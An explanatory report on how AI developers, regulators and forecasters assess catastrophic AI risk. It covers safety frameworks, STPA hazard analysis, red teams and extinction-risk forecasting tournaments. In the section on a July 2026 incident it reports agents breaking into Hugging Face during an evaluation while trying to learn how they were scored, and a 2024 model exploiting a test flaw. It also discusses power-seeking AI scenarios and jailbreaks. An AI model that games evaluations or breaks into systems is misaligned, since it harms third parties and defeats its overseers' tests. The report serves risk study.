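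Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", by identifying ways a model could cause severe harm and working out the minimum ability each one requires. In the version of its framework published in September 2025, it defined several levels partly by the additional expected harm a model would cause, so those definitions involve probability. The table compares that version with OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

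| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that evades control or sabotages | Threshold | Research category | Exploratory threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | None | Handled by other policies | Threshold |

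The companies disagree partly because they set different bars for severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not meet Anthropic's. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands that argument but thinks Anthropic has to deal with cyberattacks in practice. Anthropic seems to agree where the law is concerned, since the industry-wide rules it proposed in June 2026 would prioritize four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

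OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company now relies on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for violations. This may be sensible, since manipulation tends to build up over many conversations and a pre-release test could easily miss it. But it also means no measured level of persuasive ability would oblige OpenAI to hold a model back.

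### What the EU Code adds

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, have less freedom to choose which risks to assess. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three companies signed it. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

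The Code requires developers to write scenarios for each risk they identify, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers defined in advance. These steps put Kaplan and Garrick's three questions into a regulatory document. But developers may give their estimates in numbers, on a risk matrix or in words. They must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, while risk estimates are optional. A company could therefore satisfy the Code with a capability threshold and a sentence describing the risk as low.

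Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so the company has to assess those risks separately for the Code. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic says it will use other documents where regulators require more.

### STPA and the chatbot that calls a nurse

The Code requires companies to write scenarios, and hazard analysis gives them a way to find less obvious ones. Touzet and colleagues include systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) among the techniques that analysts could adapt to AI. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA because many accidents happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. STPA starts from the instructions that keep a system safe, whereas FMEA starts from the ways a component can break.

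Take a clinic whose chatbot answers patients' questions and passes urgent cases to a nurse. An analyst would go through four steps.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss is a patient who suffers serious harm because care came too late. The hazard is an urgent patient waiting without any nurse knowing.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who instructs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the chatbot's rules, the chatbot alerts the nurse, and the nurse calls the patient. The patient's messages, the nurse's replies and the managers' monthly reports are the feedback.
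3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each instruction and asks how it could cause the hazard. For the hand-off to the nurse, there are four possibilities.

| The hand-off is | Example |
|---|---|
| not given | A patient calls his chest pain "a bit of heartburn", and the chatbot offers advice about diet. |
| given wrongly | The chatbot passes on hundreds of routine questions, and an urgent patient waits behind them. |
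| given too late | The chatbot recognizes an emergency but finishes its 12 standard questions first. |
| stopped too soon | The patient writes "feeling better now", and the chatbot cancels the alert before the nurse has seen it. |

4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each of these might happen. The chatbot might cancel an alert because its designers told it to close conversations when patients sound satisfied. An alert might also go unread because the nurse has logged out, while the chatbot treats "sent" as "seen".

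Nothing broke in the last scenario. The message system delivered the alert and the chatbot followed its rules, so someone listing only the parts that could break could easily miss it. The scenario leads to a requirement that the alert stay open until a nurse confirms it, and that the system telephone someone else after five minutes without an answer. The clinic can test that requirement before opening the service.

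STPA does not show which of the four failures is most likely. The designers need to know this because fixing one failure can worsen another. If they make the chatbot more willing to alert the nurse, it will miss fewer urgent cases but pass on more routine ones, which lengthens the queue. To choose the right setting, they need to estimate how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### How STPA compares with FMEA

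Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment in 2015 in which 21 students analysed software for safety-critical systems using STPA, FMEA or fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements but took beginners longer. In a later case study, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a car collision avoidance system and concluded that the results were similar.

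These findings show at most a modest advantage for STPA. The experiment was small, its participants were novices, and it counted requirements rather than accidents prevented, so a trivial requirement counted as much as one that would save a life.

There is less evidence for AI. Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to image-generating models, looking at how developers prepare the data, how they combine models into a product and how people use it. Both methods found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, many of them in the connections between models, users and development teams. The study demonstrated the methods but did not measure what the analysts missed. Still, it supports examining the whole product, which capability tests of a single model do not do.

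### Red teams and catalogues

In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues described the work of Microsoft's red team on more than 100 AI products. The team starts from what a product can do and what harm could follow, then looks for ways to cause that harm, without first drawing a control structure. One case concerned how a chatbot responds to a person in distress. Another involved an ordinary security flaw in an outdated component of a video-processing tool. A benchmark of AI abilities would not have found that flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

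Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that, unlike a benchmark, which measures known harms, a red team can find new ones. But the number of failures their team found across 100 products is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the team chose where to look and kept trying until something failed.

Red teams can also examine a known threat more thoroughly. In October 2026, Anthropic met its January 2027 goal of building an internal method at least as good as all its bug bounty participants at getting past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the automated system it used. The system should strengthen protection against a threat already on the list, but it will not add new threats to the list.

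Catalogues, by contrast, cover many threats in little depth. The MIT AI Risk Repository supplied the list from which Saeri and colleagues started. In the repository's first version, from 2024, the average published framework covered about a third of the repository's categories, and none covered more than about 70%. Anyone who relied on a single framework would probably have missed most of the kinds of risk that others had identified. Ranking the entries has proved harder than collecting them, and the survey by Saeri and colleagues did little to narrow the list.

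*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers only six risks, but in more depth, mapping each one step by step from hazard to harm. Unlike a one-line catalogue entry, each pathway shows where someone could interrupt it. None of the three companies has a separate threshold for two of the six risks, environmental and geopolitical.

### Adding estimates to a systematic list

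Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to get both breadth and estimates. They argue that current methods test a few selected threats and leave the reasons for the selection undocumented. Their framework has three main parts:

- Assessors build the threat list from a taxonomy of what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect.
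- They trace pathways in both directions, forwards from the system's features and backwards from harms.
- They place each scenario in a band for likelihood and another for severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

The chatbot shows what this adds to STPA. Suppose it handles a million conversations a year, of which 10,000 are urgent. Assessors think it fails to alert the nurse in between 0.1% and 1% of urgent cases, and that between 1% and 10% of the patients it misses suffer serious harm. The lowest and highest estimates are:

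10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 serious harms a year

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 serious harms a year

Each band covers a factor of ten, so multiplying the two gives an answer that covers a factor of 100. A third uncertain step of the same width would raise that to 1,000. Suppose the clinic stages 5,000 urgent conversations and the chatbot misses 20, or 0.4%. The range then narrows to between about 0.4 and 4 serious harms a year. Wisakanto and colleagues intend their framework to work this way, using scenarios to guide the tests and the results to correct the estimates.

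The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a clinic's chatbot. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts the way Rasmussen's team divided a reactor into pumps and valves. A model may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and they recommend a large buffer for unknown risks, much as Benjamin and colleagues did for new rockets.

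If a total looked alarming or absurd, as NASA's Apollo estimate did, critics could use the framework's written assumptions to challenge one band without dismissing the rest.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Published lists of AI threats already included parts of this. OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattack ability and was studying autonomous replication, Anthropic had listed the undermining of research at other AI developers, and *AI 2027* had described a model that could hack into other servers if it escaped. OpenAI had also reported a small precedent in 2024, when a model used a flaw in the set-up of a cybersecurity test to get the answer. But these warnings mostly involved malicious users or an AI with harmful aims of its own. According to METR, the agents in July seem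 mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. As thezvi points out, much of the harm was incidental, whereas Anthropic's scenarios for misaligned AI focus on intentional harm. The setting was also unusual, since only about a tenth of the risks in the first MIT repository arose before a model's release. These sources had described most of the elements of the incident, but none had combined them into the scenario that occurred or estimated its probability.

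### Measuring ability or measuring risk

Touzet and colleagues object that a model's abilities are a source of risk, not the risk itself. A test score is one input to a risk model, which also needs to cover who might attack, whom they would target and what obstacles they would face. For example, two models could have the same score on a biology test, but one is available only to 5,000 vetted scientists and the other can be downloaded by anyone. Both are on the same side of any capability threshold, but the downloadable one is far more dangerous.

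Harm can also start before AI reaches a capability threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Reactor designers similarly overlooked small leaks.

Defenders of thresholds reply that outsiders can check whether a model passed a test and whether the required filters were running, but can't verify that it has a 0.3% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some required filters had not been running, a gap that lasted 11 months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Because the filters were required, this was a clear failure whatever the probability of an attack. Thresholds also affect decisions.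 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model that summer because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The reply was stronger when the tests were harder for the models. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show how far past the threshold the latest one is. By August, Axios reports, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer captured the improvements in its models.

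Capability thresholds can depend heavily on judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to pin down. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's own pace was too uncertain to show whether it had doubled. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

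thezvi expects AI companies to change a capability threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. That may lead to good decisions, but it makes the companies' promises much harder to check. Companies can also change their safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not yet specify how the company would respond to critical abilities, the higher of its two levels. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

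Anthropic's risk reports, introduced in February, are meant to go beyond thresholds and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. For misaligned AI, the August report breaks the risk into the probability that a problem occurs, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is a PRA in outline, and close to what Touzet and colleagues want. But Anthropic states many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and the resulting harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall rating went from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

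Nobody can multiply those phrases without first assigning numbers to them. If "very unlikely" means 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent a fifth of the harm, the product is 0.2%. If it means 10% and safeguards would fail to prevent half, the product is 5%, or 25 times as much. Anthropic's staff could find out how far they disagree by each writing down their own numbers before they agree on the words. Sherman Kent's Board found out too late, after it had agreed on the words.

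## The 2022 tournament on extinction risk

Anthropic called its overall risk "low" without giving a percentage. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for percentages in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 172 questions covered threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some would have answers within two years, and others not until 2100.

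### How the tournament worked

From June to October, the participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers knew that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that feedback is slow and that distant outcomes lack good short-term proxies.

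The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that ran past 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best.

The medians for AI come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The other figures come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it.

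| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

"Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The 3% estimate is the median from only 29 AI experts, who may not be typical of their field. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the tournament ended.

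Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views despite months of argument. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

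The Forecasting Research Institute then brought people worried about AI and sceptics together for a second study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would narrow that gap by only about one point. They were closer on the probability that AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

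People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%. Better forecasters may worry less, but superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

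### What the gap does to a budget

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters'. To see how this difference could affect spending, suppose a funder can put $10 million into either AI safety research or a vaccination programme that will save 10,000 lives. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. The table gives the expected number of deaths that the research would prevent, which is this number times the probability of extinction times an invented value for the share of the risk that the research would remove.

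| Share of AI extinction risk removed | At 0.38% | At 3% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 304 | 2,400 | Vaccines |
| 0.01% | 3,040 | 24,000 | Depends on the probability |
| 0.1% | 30,400 | 240,000 | AI research |

Using a probability of 3% instead of 0.38% changes the decision only if the research would remove between about 0.004% and 0.033% of the risk. The tournament had no question about that share, which could easily be more uncertain than the probability.

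The gap matters even less to a funder who has already set money aside for extinction risks. The superforecasters thought AI about 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and the experts thought it about 5.5 times as likely, though different experts assessed each risk. Participants who gave a high figure for one risk tended to give high figures for the others, so the groups disagreed much more about the total risk of extinction than about each threat's share of it.

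The institute asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey the superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI for the $50 billion. They also estimated a 4% chance of a nuclear war that killed more than 10% of people, against 2.13% for an AI catastrophe of that size. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

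### The questions with answers by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on each of four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
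|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but their results are less impressive than four independent successes because all four tests depend on the same fast improvement in language models. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. For example, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

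Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change.

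The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, so a funder could not settle the dispute about extinction by trusting the participants who had been more accurate so far.

The mistakes about AI progress do matter in another way, because the extinction estimates depend partly on when powerful AI arrives. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a further survey. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. These answers are consistent only if the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at most about a 22.5% chance. The same calculation for the experts, whose median rose from 2% to 6%, gives at most about a third. These limits are rough, because medians do not have to obey the rules of probability exactly. Anyone who now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain, but otherwise agrees with one of the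 groups, should put the risk of extinction at about 1% if they agree with the superforecasters or 6% if they agree with the experts.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic.

Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for this to work. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

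Alternatively, forecasters can use a theory, but they have none for AI comparable to the one astronomers use for asteroids. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how often it happens because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency.

That leaves personal judgement, backed by a forecaster's record, as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates feelings "dressed up as numbers" and point out that they vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor would not believe a forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, even if the forecaster had a good record on elections.

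They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They don't examine reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. One such reason is that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, as the tournament's first results showed.

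Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about political legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so a foundation dividing its own money could accept the whole argument and still use the numbers. They also support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a relevant record.

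### A hundred million forecasts

Their most original argument concerns rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

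F is the better forecaster, but showing this would take an enormous number of forecasts. Only 1% of the questions have a true probability below 1%, and even on those the two forecasters' estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by several tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of being ahead. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

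These figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1%. Around five of those events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. So someone can detect G's error by collecting 1,000 forecasts of rare events, such as whether a particular bank will fail this year. But nobody has 1,000 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster who is well calibrated about banks may not be well calibrated about AI.

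Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. But the average is the right number for a funder, because it determines the expected loss.

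The way a question is asked can affect forecasts far more than the scoring rule does. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave odds (1 in X) put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organizers, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

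### The number behind a refusal

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. Suppose it rejects a measure that costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and 1% of that is $80 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above:

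$1 billion / $80 trillion = 1 in 80,000

A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the measure is therefore acting as if the probability is lower than that. It might have good reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work or objecting to its effect on people's freedom, but it is still making a judgement about the probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Such policies are a good place to start, since nobody needs a reliable probability to justify them. But this test excludes expensive policies that would help only if the risk is high. A reader of the essay asked why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also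 a judgement about probabilities.

Another reader raised a problem that matters more for setting priorities. A single probability of extinction from AI already includes a guess about everyone's future safety work, so it can't be used to estimate what an additional project would achieve. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect one, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no obvious baseline of that kind, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a good product.

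### Fat tails

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, separately objects that forecasters in tournaments mostly predict whether an event will happen, while the damage depends on the event's size. When losses have "fat tails", meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, a forecaster can be right about the probability and badly wrong about the expected loss.

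The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. In a simple model that covers only deaths, the chance of an event being at least *x* times as deadly as the threshold is *x* to the power of −α, so a smaller α makes very high death tolls more likely. If α is 3, the average event above the threshold kills 75 people. If α is 0.8, and no event can kill more than eight billion people, the average is about 11,000. Two forecasters could therefore both answer 62% and get the same score while disagreeing about the expected deaths by a factor of more than 140.

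This is a good reason not to rank threats by the chance of crossing one low threshold. It is less of a problem for extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed by definition. Asking about several thresholds also helps. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%, which implies that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. The superforecasters' estimates imply about 18%.

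### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. His argument has six premises, so readers can examine each part of the estimate separately. He assigned each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
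| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, perhaps over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power over their future | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

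0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

None of the six figures comes from a theory or a record of past cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection still applies. But people who disagree with the total can identify which premises they disagree with. A sceptic who thinks making AI safe is fairly easy, and gives the third premise 10% instead of 40%, gets a total of 1.3%. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise almost certain gets 7.9%. The first four premises give about a 14% chance of an event that does damage on the scale of $1 trillion. People would notice such an event long before an extinction.

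The premises also help estimate what share of the risk a project would remove, which the tournament did not provide. If a research programme lowered the probability of the third premise from 40% to 36%, it would remove a tenth of the total risk. Lowering the probability of the last premise by four percentage points would remove only about 4% of the total. A funder can use these estimates to compare, for example, work on safer designs with laws that weaken the incentive to deploy unsafe systems.

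Carlsmith's total covers only one way AI could lead to disaster. It leaves out people deliberately using AI to kill, for example. Treating it as the whole risk from AI would be the same mistake as studying one accident sequence at Surry and ignoring the others. Splitting an event into required steps can also push an estimate down.

### What newer panels add

The institute's 2026 survey asked experts how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100, given different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The median estimate was 2% for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

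These answers are easier to update than a single figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports an earlier round in which experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk. The 23% and 28% are shaky, because the question asked people to predict how others would judge progress, and the institute had to correct its first description of the results.

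The pace of AI progress would also change how a funder should divide its money. The median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about two thirds if it is rapid. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament differed by about as much on AI's share of the risk. Dividing each group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by its median probability of a catastrophe from any cause gives about 24% for the superforecasters (2.13% out of 9%) and 60% for the experts (12% out of 20%).

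Comparing estimates from different panels requires checking how each defined "catastrophe". Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, describes that level as intolerable under most risk frameworks. The tournament's AI experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.35% chance, but their definition required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, while a million deaths were enough in the survey.

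### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make forecasts more accurate. It also points out that one AI model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August, found that no system on ForecastBench reliably beat those prices.

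Metaculus's contests avoid some of these problems, because its professional forecasters answer new questions each season and the bots can't see their answers. The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, and zero means a tie. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened on a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 is like the bots giving it 57%, and a score of −0.26 is like them giving it 69.8%.

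The bots therefore now match human forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. There is much less evidence of how well they forecast distant or very unusual events. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The author supports such a treaty and did not change his mind, reasoning that the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

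AI systems have no more past extinctions to learn from than people do, so they don't solve the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But they do lower the cost of forecasting. One of the systems produced a forecast in five minutes for $8, so a team could ask about the same threat in 50 different wordings for $400 and see how much the answer changes.

Testing a forecaster on 1,000 rare events would cost about $8,000 at that price, and the funder would have to wait for the results. The test could reveal a system that, like G, never gives a probability below 1%, and the funder could then stop using it for unlikely threats. Passing would show that a system can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100 for events like bank failures, but the funder would still have to judge whether it could do the same for AI catastrophes.

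## Forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks and a laboratory trial

In 2025, researchers checked some of the assumptions behind forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks, a smaller catastrophe than extinction, for which forecasts can't be checked until 2100. Forecasters estimated how much AI would add to the danger of an attack, and a laboratory trial measured how much AI helped beginners.

### Estimates tied to what AI can do

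Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a given level of ability. In one, AI matched the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

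Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Participants in the 2022 extinction tournament had also underestimated AI's test scores.

A funder could use the conditional estimate to decide how to respond to this news, because it implies that the risk is five times as high as the experts had thought. The 0.3% estimate alone would not have been enough. But people do not always change their minds as they say they will. Later in 2025, after the milestone, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts a slightly broader question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The question also counted outbreaks that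 did $1 trillion in damage, yet the median answer was still 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but a funder who had raised the estimate to 1.5% would have been well above the second panel's median.

### How much risk the safeguards would remove

The experts also considered a future in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25%. They then assumed three safeguards:

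- Developers keep their most advanced models on their own computers, so that nobody can download one and strip out its protections.
- They defend the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.
- The law requires companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they are ordering.

With all three in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The reduction is:

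1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

That is 68% of the total risk and 89% of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the 0.3% baseline in this scenario. Forecasters in the extinction tournament were not asked for this kind of figure.

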